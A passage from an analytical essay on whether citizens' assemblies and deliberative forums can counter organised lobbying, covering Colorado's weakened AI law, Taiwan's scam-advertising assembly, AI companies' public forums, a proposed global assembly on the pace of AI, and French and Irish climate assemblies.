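1.96 × √(0.25/52 + 0.25/67) ≈ 0.18,

or 18 percentage points. For the national groups the figure is about nine points. Comparing each person's answers before and after deliberation gives a more precise estimate, but a legislator who doubted the result could still have pointed out that only 52 of the participants were Coloradans.

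In the same month, Polis set up a working group on the Act that met in private. Business and technology groups were often on one side, with civil-rights and labour groups on the other. According to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*, the members disagreed over liability, appeals and several definitions, but in March 2026 Polis announced that they had unanimously agreed on a new framework.

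The framework dropped joint and several liability. The developer and the deployer would each be liable only for their own share of the fault, so the software company in the earlier example would owe $20,000 at most. Companies would get 90 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. Deployers would have to offer human review of an unfavourable decision "to the extent commercially reasonable", a looser requirement than the 2024 Act's.

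On 12 May, the legislature passed Senate Bill 189, which was based on this framework. The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) reports that its passage attracted little attention after two years of argument. The description of the main changes below is based on *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that supported the original Act.

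| | 2024 Act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to take care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | None |
| Risk-management programmes and impact assessments | Deployers | None |
| Notice that a system is helping to make a decision | Yes | Yes |
| Right to correct inaccurate data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review of an unfavourable decision | Where technically feasible | In some cases |
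| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
| Start date | February 2026, then June 2026 | January 2027 |

EPIC adds that many of the industries most likely to use these systems are exempt. The lawyer David Stauss, quoted in Duball's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*, points out that the law's duties apply only when a system "materially influences" a decision. The law's reach will also depend on how the attorney general defines that phrase, which has yet to happen. Culpepper's theory of quiet politics suggests that companies will have the most influence over details like this, now that the public argument has ended.

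The technology industry got most of what it wanted, but the legislature faced other pressures besides lobbying. Polis had disliked the Act from the start. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn it in April 2026, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. Some schools and smaller employers feared that appeals would take up most of their staff's time. The civil-rights and labour groups also accepted the framework, perhaps because they expected a worse one if they refused. Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told Colorado Public Radio that he was "not happy" with how much he had cut.

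The Colorado case does not show that deliberation is weak against lobbying, or give any evidence that it is strong. No state body had commissioned the Stanford poll or promised to respond to it, so legislators could ignore it without explaining why. The working group had the governor's backing, and its members could have made it harder to pass any bill they disliked.

The Colorado legislature could easily have run a real test of whether public deliberation reduces the influence of vested interests. Before the working group finished, it could have asked a few hundred randomly chosen Coloradans whether developers should share liability, and promised a public reply. If they had said yes and the legislature had still refused after the companies objected, that would have been evidence that deliberation has a weak effect. If the legislature had kept shared liability despite those objections, the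 citizens' verdict would have been a plausible reason.

### Taiwan's assembly on fraudulent advertising

Taiwan's government commissioned a forum on AI-generated scam advertisements and then regulated the platforms that carried them. By early 2024, Taiwanese users of Facebook and other platforms were seeing many advertisements in which AI-generated versions of famous people recommended fake investments. The platforms earned money from these advertisements, so they had a reason to resist strict checks.

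Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, then led by Audrey Tang, sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers. It then chose about 450 volunteers to form a group that resembled the population. On 23 March 2024 they met online in groups of about ten, using the automated moderator that Stanford had developed for deliberative polls. They discussed how large platforms should deal with false and fraudulent material, and strongly supported making platforms verify advertisers and share responsibility for losses.

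The cabinet approved a draft law on fraud on 9 May, less than seven weeks later, and the legislature passed it on 12 July. Large advertising platforms must now check advertisers' identities, disclose who paid for each advertisement and remove fraudulent ones within 24 hours of an official notice. Platforms that fail to do so can be fined and made to compensate victims. In May 2025 the ministry fined Meta NT$1 million (about $33,000) over two Facebook advertisements that did not fully disclose who had commissioned or funded them.

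Taiwan's government was already moving towards such a law before the assembly met, although Tang often presents the law as a result of the assembly and the timing is consistent with that. In 2023 Taiwan had amended its securities law to make platforms partly liable for unlawful investment advertisements, and by 2024 public anger about fraud gave every party a reason to go further. The assembly endorsed an approach that ministers favoured and may have strengthened a few details, so its influence was probably "continuous" or "enriching" in Vrydagh's terms.

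Taiwan's assembly may still have been useful politically, because a ministry that can point to a random sample of citizens is harder to accuse of censorship than one that has consulted only officials and companies. But Taiwan would very likely have passed a fraud law in 2024 without the assembly, and there is no record of ministers opposing a proposal beforehand and then adopting it because of the assembly.

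### Forums run with AI companies

The largest deliberations on AI have had help from the companies that sell it. Meta held its first forum in 2022, on bullying in virtual reality, with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. It has since held several more with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In November 2025, the lab ran an Industry-Wide Forum with Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal.

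| Forum | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Chatbots |
| Meta, October 2024 | About 900 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | AI agents |
| Meta, on wearable devices | 550 in India and the United States | Privacy and user controls |
| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | 503 in India and the United States | AI agents |

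These figures come from four Stanford summaries of deliberative polls: *Navigating the Future of AI*, *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, *AI Wearables* and *People Shaping AI*. Stanford researchers wrote up the results of the polls. For example, Chang, Ciesla and colleagues' *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) covers the 2023 forum.

In October 2024, participants considered 19 proposals about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users. They wanted to choose whether an agent remembers their past behaviour, rather than have it do so by default. They preferred agents that ask clarifying questions and tell users which tasks they have completed. They were more willing to let an agent help with a personal relationship if the other person knew about it.

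The Industry-Wide Forum produced similar results. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but were open to riskier uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. They also thought an agent should ask people about their cultural norms instead of guessing. Academics and non-profit groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, had checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy.

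These preferences are all plausible, and some would cost a company money, since people who must opt in to data collection tend to share less data. But the sponsors also benefited. After the 2024 forum, participants in several countries had a more positive view of AI, and the share of participants in Turkey who had used AI rose from nearly 70 to 84 per cent. Fewer participants agreed that proactive agents are intrusive. Participants also became less convinced that AI would make people feel less lonely, so the results were not simply promotional. Still, a company that gains customers from a forum has a reason to hold one even if it ignores the recommendations.

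### Have the forums changed any products?

The companies' public reactions to the Industry-Wide Forum were warm but noncommittal. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the participants' views "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", meaning security, privacy and safeguards. If these were already Cohere's priorities, the forum confirmed its plans rather than changing them. Stanford's announcement gives no example of a product that any of the six companies changed.

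Anthropic's work with the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023 provides better evidence of an effect. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, the opinion-mapping program from the Uber case in Taiwan, to propose and vote on principles for an AI model. The researchers trained an experimental model on the result and found it less biased in some areas than one trained on Anthropic's own principles. Anthropic then added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3, released in March 2024. This changed a product, but the change was small and few people inside the company would have opposed it.

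The public's role did not grow after that. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, notes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small team at Anthropic wrote Claude's new constitution, published in January 2026, with advice from outside experts and the model itself. Landemore also advised OpenAI on a 2023 programme that paid ten teams to develop ways of gathering public input. She says the programme fell far short of what a company of OpenAI's reach could have supported. In 2025 OpenAI revised parts of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, after surveying about 1,000 people, but they answered individually and did not deliberate.

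Press coverage has sometimes changed a company's rules faster than public deliberation has. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed the passages allowing this after the reporters asked about them. It had already held two forums on generative AI by then, but the passages had stayed in place.

In *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025), Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford lab, draws the opposite lesson from that episode. She argues that companies need to ask the public because a small group of people in each company decides how AI behaves, and the public can't see how they decide. She is right that a forum is better than no public input. The alternative is often a private meeting, and when a company publishes people's considered views, critics can at least quote those views if the company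 ignores them.

The main objection is that companies choose which questions the public may answer. Participants in these forums have considered how an agent should use their data or when it should ask permission. They have not been able to decide whether a company should release an agent, how quickly it should build a more powerful one, or who should pay when an agent causes harm. The industry fought hardest over that last question in Colorado. Outside experts can make the briefing on a question fair, but they may have no say in choosing the question.

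*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes judging public deliberations on AI by how much power over a decision the organisation has handed over. Most company forums rank low on this measure because the company chooses the questions and doesn't have to respond to the advice. A company could easily improve on this by letting an independent body set part of the agenda and by publishing a response to each result, with reasons for rejecting any advice. Its willingness to do so would also help outsiders tell whether it wanted advice or publicity.

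### Assemblies held by public bodies

Public authorities have begun to hold their own forums on AI, most of them small. In 2026, Snohomish County in Washington State asked 40 randomly selected residents how its departments should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they met over three weekends and spent more than 1,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours each. They considered bias, accuracy and the environmental effects of data centres, as well as the possible benefits to county services, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

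The county is well placed to act on them because it controls its own departments and needs no outside permission. The subject also seems to have stayed out of party politics. Two county council members, the Democrat Jared Mead and the Republican Nate Nehring, spoke at New America's November event on the results. But few companies have much at stake in how one county uses AI, so even full adoption would not show how a government would respond if a powerful industry objected.

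A public forum can meet too late to influence a law. In early 2024 Belgium, which then held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, brought 60 randomly selected people together over three weekends to advise on AI. But European negotiators had already agreed the main terms of the EU's AI Act, Europe's most important law on the subject, in December 2023, so the panel's recommendations could not affect it.

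An Irish parliamentary committee has called for a citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics, one of 85 recommendations in its first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The committee cannot set up an assembly itself, and the current government has so far chosen not to hold one on any subject. Ireland's experience with citizens' assemblies therefore does not make one on AI likely.

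California runs a website, Engaged California, that hosts AI-assisted discussions about how AI affects work and society. Gardels notes in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* that one of the site's main designers, the former judge Tino Cuéllar, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and takes this as a good sign for public input at the company. Cuéllar's role there is also a reason for the state to keep the people who run the site separate from the companies its users discuss.

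Most governments still rely on open consultations. Fewer than 1 per cent of people have responded to consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States. When the White House asked for comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025, it received about 10,000, equal to 0.003 per cent of the American population.

A White House consultation is unrepresentative because people decide for themselves whether to write in, not simply because few people do. The 40 people in Snohomish County were only about 0.005 per cent of its residents, but the county chose them by lottery.

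### A global assembly on the pace of AI

The most ambitious proposal would ask citizens of every country how fast companies should develop the most powerful AI systems. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), Landemore, Tang and the researcher Andrew Sorota argued for choosing citizens at random to govern AI. The idea became more topical on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down until safety work and outside oversight could catch up. OpenAI's Sam Altman and several other industry leaders backed him.

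In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), published 11 days later, Landemore and Tang argue that the companies cannot slow down by agreement alone. Each company fears that another will race ahead, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other. The two problems are linked, because American companies and officials use competition with China as their main argument against binding rules.

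Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare alone. The stag is the better prize, so nobody wants to leave unless they expect someone else to. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this for one company:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
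| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 3 |

If the company thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p to it and racing is worth 3, so it will slow down only if p is above 75 per cent. With enough assurance about its rival, the company will slow down without being forced. Landemore and Tang say this assurance requires a way to verify what each company is doing and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access to their systems, but a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators whom the companies engage and who apply the companies' own definitions of risk. A citizens' assembly that represented the world's population, independent of companies and governments, is meant to provide the credibility that these evaluators lack.

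The argument fails if the players value winning more than Landemore and Tang assume. If the 3 in the bottom left of the table were a 5, the best outcome for a company would be to race against a rival who has slowed down. Racing would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, so no amount of trust would persuade the company to slow down. President Trump seems to see the competition with China this way. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI, wins". An assembly could help governments that want to slow down but distrust one another, though not a government that wants to win.

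In the five national polls that Hendrix compares, between 55 and 77 per cent of Americans said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, with Democrats more worried than Republicans. The results vary partly because the questions were worded differently. In *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, an interview with Tang (Frazier, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier notes that polls give only a broad idea of how people would judge particular proposals. Deliberation could show whether people still want a slowdown after hearing the argument about China, and what they would give up for it. Democrats and Republicans are also further apart on slowing AI down than on safety testing, so deliberation has more disagreement to reduce.

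It is much less clear who would give a global assembly its authority. If 100 seats were allocated by population, about 18 members would come from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. Few American politicians would let such a body set limits on American companies. Members from authoritarian countries might also fear reprisals at home for contradicting their government, even if the organisers were independent. The 2021 Global Assembly set a precedent when 100 people chosen by a worldwide lottery deliberated about climate change for 68 hours. They presented their conclusions at that year's UN climate summit, but no government had agreed to act on them.

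The United Nations could be a more official venue for public deliberation on AI. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes two bodies that the General Assembly created in August 2025: a scientific panel to assess evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue to build agreement between countries. A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI wants to make local assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of these talks. This would let citizens be heard, but neither UN body can order a company to stop training a model, so neither could give an assembly that power.

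Landemore accepts that a citizens' constitution for AI would not be legally binding. In her August essay, she compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. She suggests that countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to preferential supplies of chips. The threat of losing these supplies would put pressure on countries that depend on others for chips. It would have the least effect on the United States, whose cooperation the plan needs most, because American companies design most of the advanced chips.

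Even supporters of citizens' assemblies see their slowness as a problem. An assembly usually takes months, and a global one would need translators, local organisers and a lottery covering countries without reliable population records. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes dividing the work between citizens and specialists. Assemblies are well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept, which usually doesn't require diagnosing an urgent technical incident. Citizens might decide, for example, that no company should train a more powerful system until outsiders have confirmed that it can contain its last one. Specialists would then apply that rule within days, although they would also gain the power to interpret it.

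Landemore proposes starting with a faster and weaker process. AI companies would use their chatbots to interview huge numbers of people and produce a draft constitution within months. Participants would then improve the draft through online discussions, and national assemblies and a global one could amend or replace it if there was time. She admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy because it would leave out people who do not use the products. She also cites an investigation in which The Economist compared 25 leading models with a survey of people in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. Such models might distort what people said in the interviews.

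This plan is faster because it gives up the independence that makes an assembly credible. The companies whose pace is in question would ask the questions, and their models would summarise the answers. Landemore suggests having several companies' models check one another, which would expose some errors but do less to correct a bias that all the companies share, such as a preference for asking how AI should behave over asking whether to build it. If time ran out after the first stage, the world would have a constitution for AI produced largely by AI companies.

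## When do governments act on recommendations that organised interests oppose?

Governments carry out many recommendations from citizens' forums, but are much more likely to act on cheap and familiar ones. Few studies record whether organised interests opposed a recommendation, so the best evidence on contested recommendations comes from individual countries. In France and Ireland, governments adopted parts of their climate assemblies' reports but dropped or weakened several measures that would have cost airlines, car makers or farmers money.

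### How often do governments adopt recommendations?

The most widely quoted figures come from the OECD's 2020 survey of mini-publics, in which Chwalisz found data on implementation for 55 cases. Public authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76 per cent of these cases, all of them in 36 per cent and none in 11 per cent.

The survey covered 289 cases, according to Bürgerrat's *Catching the deliberative wave* (2020), so the implementation figures leave out four-fifths of them. The missing cases probably did worse, because an authority that ignored its forum has little reason to publish a progress report. We know that authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations in 42 cases. The true share of cases that reached that level could be anywhere from 15 per cent, if none of the missing cases did, to 96 per cent, if all of them did.

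Chwalisz also says that researchers need to find out whether authorities pick the proposals that cost least or already fit their plans. In *Cherry-picking participation*, Font, Smith and colleagues (2017) studied that question in Spain by following 571 proposals from 39 participatory processes that 25 municipalities ran between 2007 and 2011. Most of the processes were not mini-publics. They included strategic plans, advisory councils, one-off workshops and participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend part of a town's money. In 2014 the researchers used official records and 162 interviews to find out what happened to each proposal.

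The municipalities had fully implemented 35 per cent of the proposals. They had changed or only partly implemented about 31 per cent, and had rejected or abandoned about as many. Font and colleagues then estimated how much each trait of a proposal affected its chance of full implementation, holding the other traits constant:

| Trait | Chance with the trait | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full support from both the governing party and the responsible officials | 46% | 17% |
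| Challenges the municipality's existing policy or practice | 26% | 42% |
| Comes from a participatory budget | 51% | 30% |

Expensive proposals were about 20 percentage points more likely to fail than cheap ones. The town's size, its wealth, its experience of public participation and the ideology of its governing party made no detectable difference.

These estimates may be too favourable to the municipalities, since the worst-run processes often left no records to study. The interviews also took place at least three years after the proposals, and by then officials may have found it easy to say they had always supported whatever the town did. That would exaggerate the importance of official support.

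A bigger limitation for our purposes is that the study did not record whether companies or campaign groups opposed a proposal. Many of the proposals, such as a walking trail from a castle, were too small to interest lobbyists. Proposals that an industry fights should do worse, because its opposition gives politicians and officials a reason to withhold support, but we cannot estimate how much worse from the Spanish data.

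### How a high adoption rate can hide a defeat

Suppose an assembly makes 20 recommendations about a new technology. Nobody objects to 14 of them, which include a public information campaign and more money for research. The other six include licensing and liability rules that would reduce the industry's profits, and the industry opposes all six. Two governments could respond in very different ways and report the same adoption rate:

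| | Uncontested recommendations adopted | Contested recommendations adopted | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government A | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 | 70% |
| Government B | 9 of 14 | 5 of 6 | 70% |

Government A has given the industry everything it wanted. If each contested recommendation would prevent ten times as much harm as an uncontested one, Government A has secured 14 of a possible 74 units of benefit (19 per cent), while Government B has secured 59 (80 per cent).

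A count of adopted recommendations would be more informative if it reported contested ones separately and left out anything the government had already planned to do. In Vrydagh's study of the Brussels transport panel, leaving out what was already planned reduced the number of fully adopted ideas from 32 to 7.

### France's Citizens' Convention for Climate

President Emmanuel Macron announced the Citizens' Convention for Climate in April 2019, after the yellow vest protests, which had begun partly over higher fuel taxes. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, had to propose ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Macron promised that, "without filter", he would put their proposals to parliament or a referendum, or turn them directly into regulations.

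The members of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate met from October 2019 to June 2020 and agreed on 149 proposals. Legal experts helped them write texts that parliament could debate without redrafting, which was meant to leave officials less room to reinterpret the proposals. On 29 June, Macron accepted all but three: a lower speed limit on motorways, a tax on dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution.

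Businesses paid little attention to the convention until Macron accepted its proposals, according to *Who’s after the French “Citizens’ Climate Convention”?* (Verheecke and Petitjean, 2021), a report by a group that investigates large companies. The car, aviation, farm chemical and advertising industries then campaigned hard against the proposals. Air France hired a lobbying firm. In a letter that a campaign group later published, the food industry's trade association opposed a ban on junk-food advertising. A motorists' association that gets about two-thirds of its budget from companies claimed more than 400,000 signatures for a petition against the "anti-drivers measures".

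The industries also had allies inside the government. The civil aviation authority produced an unpublished study estimating that a green tax on air tickets would cost €3 billion and 70,000 jobs, and airlines quoted it widely. The agriculture ministry published a note against a levy on synthetic fertiliser. Critics said both documents used crude methods and left out the benefits of the measures.

The government presented its bill in February 2021. In *Lobbys contre citoyens*, the full French version of their report, Verheecke and Petitjean (2021) compare it with 19 of the convention's best-known proposals. By their assessment, the bill left out five, postponed four, weakened seven and reduced three to almost nothing. Some examples:

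| The convention's proposal | The February 2021 bill |
|---|---|
| End domestic flights where a train takes under 4 hours | Only where a train takes under 2.5 hours, with many exceptions |
| Ban advertising for high-emission products | Ban direct advertising for fossil fuels only |
| Ban sales of high-emission new cars from 2025 | A target of at most 5% of sales, with looser emission limits |
| Put a levy on nitrogen fertiliser | Consider one in 2024 if use has not fallen as planned |
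| Make owner-occupiers and landlords renovate their homes | Obligations for landlords only |
| Ban junk-food advertising | Left out |
| Offer interest-free loans for low-emission cars | Left out |

Parliament passed the resulting Climate and Resilience Act that summer, after strengthening the bill in a few places. For example, it banned advertisements for the most polluting cars from 2028, but it kept the 2.5-hour limit for flights. Even that limit was not a clear victory for the convention, because the government had already imposed a similar one on Air France in 2020 as a condition of rescuing the airline during the pandemic.

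Estimates of how many proposals France adopted vary. The government said it was carrying out more than 100 of them in whole or in part. In March 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre counted 10 per cent that the government had taken up unchanged, 37 per cent that it had altered and 53 per cent that it had rejected. Alina Averchenkova, Arnaud Koehl and Graham Smith counted again in 2024, after later laws and budgets had added to the total. They found that France had fully implemented about a fifth of the proposals and had carried out about half in part or through an alternative measure. By their count, the adoption rate is about 20 per cent for full implementation alone and about 70 per cent if partial and alternative measures are included.

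In February 2021, before parliament had debated the bill, the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had taken their proposals into account, and 2.5 for whether its decisions would bring France closer to the emissions target. They still gave citizens' conventions 7.7 as a way to improve democracy. People who have spent nine months on proposals are likely to judge harshly any government that changes them, but the two low scores are hard to reconcile with a promise of "no filter".

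Lobbying probably explains only some of the changes. Interest-free loans would have helped car makers sell cars, and compulsory renovation would have given builders a lot of work, yet the government rejected or narrowed both. Their cost to the state or to homeowners is a more likely reason, which fits the Spanish findings. The pandemic had also brought airlines close to collapse, so ministers had reason to worry about aviation jobs even without lobbying. The case for industry influence is stronger on advertising, where the restrictions would have cost the state little but broadcasters and food companies a lot.

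Verheecke and Petitjean cannot settle the question, because much of the lobbying was private. French lobbyists had to report their activities only afterwards, so the public register for the second half of 2020 was not due until April 2021, two months after the government presented the bill. The group is also a critic of corporate power, and its table covers only the proposals it considered most important. However, people in parliament also considered some of these proposals important. Eurasia Review's *French Climate Bill Draws Fire After Government Snubs Citizens’ Convention* reports that the legislator Matthieu Orphelin called for five postponed measures, including the renovation duty and the fertiliser levy, as a way to cut emissions much further.

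### Ireland: abortion and farm emissions

Advocates of citizens' assemblies often cite Ireland as an example of governments acting on assemblies' recommendations. Bürgerrat, a German site that promotes the method, credits Irish assemblies with starting "a historic shift" on same-sex marriage and abortion. In 2017, 64 per cent of a 99-member assembly voted to allow abortion for any reason, at least in early pregnancy. A parliamentary committee then proposed a similar policy with a 12-week limit, and in May 2018 voters removed the constitutional ban by 66 to 34 per cent.

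The assembly probably helped by persuading cautious politicians that a liberal abortion law could win a referendum. But Irish opinion had been moving toward liberalisation for years, and campaigners had sought a referendum long before the assembly met. The case also provides little evidence about vested interests, because although the Catholic Church and anti-abortion groups were well organised, most of their supporters acted from moral conviction and had no income at stake.

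The same assembly later discussed climate change, and this time an industry had income at stake. Agriculture produced about a third of Ireland's greenhouse gas emissions. Eighty-nine per cent of members voted to tax farm emissions and reward farmers who stored carbon in their land. The Irish Farmers' Association opposed the tax. In 2019, the parliamentary committee that considered the assembly's report took up many of its other recommendations but not the tax, and Ireland has not introduced one.

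Eighty per cent of the members had also said they would pay higher taxes on activities that produce a lot of carbon. The government did raise its carbon tax on fuel and set a path to €100 a tonne by 2030. The assembly had supported both taxes, but only the one that would have fallen on a single well-organised group failed, as Olson's theory would predict. Ministers had other reasons to hesitate over that tax, such as low incomes on many cattle farms, and they already had a fuel tax they could simply increase.

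The Irish government formally supported a much larger share of the recommendations from its more recent assembly on biodiversity loss. The assembly met between May 2022 and January 2023, and its terms of reference sent its report to a cross-party parliamentary committee. Aoibhinn Ní Shúilleabháin, who chaired the assembly, writes in *Reflections from the Chair* (2026) that the committee backed every recommendation and that the government's 2024 response supported all but ten. There were 159 recommendations, so the government supported 94 per cent. But a government can support a recommendation without paying for it or passing a law, and it is too early to know how many of these the government will carry out.

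### Which conditions have comparative evidence?

Practitioners recommend many ways to get governments to act on a forum's report, but studies comparing successful and unsuccessful proposals support only a few. The best supported is having allies inside the administration. In the Spanish study, backing from politicians and officials mattered more than any other trait.

It also seems to help if the sponsor has the power to act and has already committed itself. Font and colleagues suggest that proposals from participatory budgets did well because the town had set money aside before residents met and residents often helped oversee the spending. This is an interpretation, as the study did not vary the commitment separately from the rest of the design.

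Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, had weak sponsors. Six House of Commons committees commissioned it, and such committees can question ministers but cannot make policy. Stephen Elstub, who studied the assembly, says in *Mini-publics and the public* (Castell and Elstub, 2024) that civil servants told the researchers they would not act on its recommendations because these were so easy to ignore.

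There is also some evidence that the quality of the process matters. Proposals had a 45 per cent chance of full implementation when the town had provided a facilitator, outside consultants and good information, and were almost 20 percentage points less likely to be rejected than proposals from processes with none of these. This support may not have made the proposals more persuasive, since a town that already intends to listen is also more likely to pay for a good process.

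The evidence for asking a narrow question is weaker. Font and colleagues expected that a long list of proposals would make cherry-picking easier, but the number of proposals had no significant effect in their main analysis, though it did when they excluded participatory budgets. The South Korean and South Australian decisions on nuclear projects also support asking a narrow question, but they are only two cases, and both governments had chosen to ask about something the public was already following.

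### Which conditions rest on single cases or opinion?

Most people who run forums say that the forums should meet before positions harden. This is plausible because politicians who have not yet taken a side can change course without embarrassment, but nobody has measured the effect across many forums. In France, the delay after the forum may have mattered more. The bill came more than seven months after Macron accepted the proposals, which gave the industries time to organise. South Korea's government accepted its forum's verdict within days. A fast decision leaves less time for lobbying, but also less time to find flaws in a proposal.

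The OECD recommends that authorities promise a public reply and report regularly on progress. Among the roughly 100 cases for which Chwalisz had data, 66 per cent of authorities discussed the recommendations with panel members in person, and 42 per cent replied through government channels or the press. After a 43-person panel advised the Australian city of Melbourne on its ten-year budget, the city printed the recommendations in an annex to the budget, in the members' own words, and explained what it had decided about each.

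No study compares what happens to recommendations with and without a duty to reply. In Ostbelgien, which has such a duty, politicians have still rejected recommendations without attracting much public attention. A reply makes it easier to see that a government has adopted only some recommendations, but this can embarrass the government only if people read the reply. Ministers can also repeat an interest group's arguments in their replies, such as a farmers' association's explanation of why a farm tax is impossible.

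Media attention should make a report harder to ignore. The British civil servants told Elstub's team that they would have felt more obliged to consider the recommendations if the public had known about them. But attention is hard to get. Scottish journalists told the researchers that they had not covered their country's assembly more because it needed to have an impact before it became a story. Elstub points out that this is circular, because the assembly needed coverage to have an impact.

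Attention also helps opponents. The French convention became famous, and industrial groups owned several of the outlets that attacked it most often. Some of these groups had a direct interest in its proposals. *Le Figaro*, for example, belongs to the family company behind the aircraft maker Dassault. Elstub thinks Macron may have done himself more harm by breaking his promise than he would have by holding no assembly. If other politicians draw the same conclusion, they may prefer forums that few people hear about.

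A guaranteed referendum is the surest way to stop a government from quietly dropping a recommendation. British Columbia's government promised in advance to hold a referendum on its assembly's proposal for a new voting system, according to Goodin and Dryzek. In 2005 almost 58 per cent voted for the proposal, but the government had set a threshold of 60 per cent, so the old system survived. Goodin and Dryzek still think this was better than the government ignoring the proposal, because the public had at least considered it.

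Referendums suit yes-or-no questions, and they expose a proposal to campaign spending, as happened with food labels in Oregon. They can also be cancelled before the vote. Macron planned one on adding environmental protection to the French constitution, but dropped it when the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording.

Allies outside the government can keep up pressure for a recommendation when ministers lose interest. In South Australia, the opposition party's support for the jury's verdict made the nuclear waste plan politically impossible. Members of the French convention formed an association, Les 150, to defend their proposals, and environmental groups joined them, but they won only limited changes. South Australia's opposition may have had more effect because it could block something new, while the French campaigners needed the government to act. Research on lobbying in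 Washington has also found that defending the status quo is usually easier than changing it.

A recommendation can still be weakened after it becomes law. John Boswell argued in *Deliberating Downstream* (2016) that researchers pay too much attention to the moment of decision. Organised interests can regain influence during implementation, when officials settle the details and most of the public has stopped watching. He suggests extending public deliberation into that stage.

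Governments can weaken a measure after passing it. The 2021 French act set a goal of halving the rate at which towns build on open land, as the convention had wanted, but parliament relaxed the rules in 2023 after many mayors objected. Colorado weakened its AI Act before most of it had taken effect. Chwalisz describes how Dakota County, Minnesota, brought back a 24-member citizens' jury to judge whether the county's land-use plan reflected the jury's recommendations. This kind of follow-up is simple and cheap, but it is still unknown whether it preserves recommendations that a powerful group opposes.

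### Would a permanent assembly or a different party help?

A permanent assembly can remind politicians of their promises after a temporary one would have disbanded. The OECD says that making deliberation a regular part of government lets governments take more hard decisions at lower cost. It gives no measurement to support this, so the claim is better read as a hope shared by experienced practitioners than as a finding.

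One obstacle is that an assembly needs someone else to present its recommendations to the people in power. Junius (2023), in *From representative to represented mini-publics*, studied this in Brussels, where a small party, Agora, won a seat in the regional parliament in 2019 and used it to speak for a standing citizens' assembly. Apart from promoting public participation, Agora's representative could take positions only on matters the assembly had considered, and normally had to abstain on the rest.

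Junius chose Agora because it had almost no reason to distort the assembly's message. Its representative still had to interpret recommendations, adapt them to the way parliament works and negotiate over them. Some differences between a recommendation and the final policy are therefore unavoidable, and do not show that anyone gave in to a lobby. However, a government less loyal to the assembly than Agora can describe a concession to an industry as interpretation. The case shows how hard it is to pass on a recommendation accurately, but not whether a permanent assembly can overcome resistance, because Agora was an opposition party with one seat.

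The party in power might also matter. *Does party ideology matter in the commissioning of deliberative mini-publics?* (Ramis-Moyano, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examined 226 European mini-publics held between 1979 and 2021. Governments of every ideology commissioned them. Social democrats commissioned the most overall, but Christian democrats dominated in Austria and were important early users in Germany.

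The parties differed more in the kind of forum they chose. Social democrats were more likely to let citizens write their own recommendations, whereas Christian democrats tended to hold short, small events that collected opinions. A party that asks only for opinions has less to adopt or reject later. The study did not cover what governments did with the results, so it does not show whether the left is more willing to overrule an industry.

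These patterns also matter for polarisation. Ramis-Moyano and colleagues suggest that advocates could either present well-designed mini-publics openly as a progressive cause or find arguments for them that appeal to the right. The first choice might win committed allies, but it could lead voters to associate the assembly with one party. Conservative voters would then have a reason to distrust its report before reading it, and a new government would have a reason to discard it.

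### Do other citizens accept the result?

Politicians might be more willing to defy an organised interest if an assembly's support made an unpopular policy acceptable to voters. Experiments suggest that such support can increase acceptance a little, mostly among people who do not already dislike the policy.

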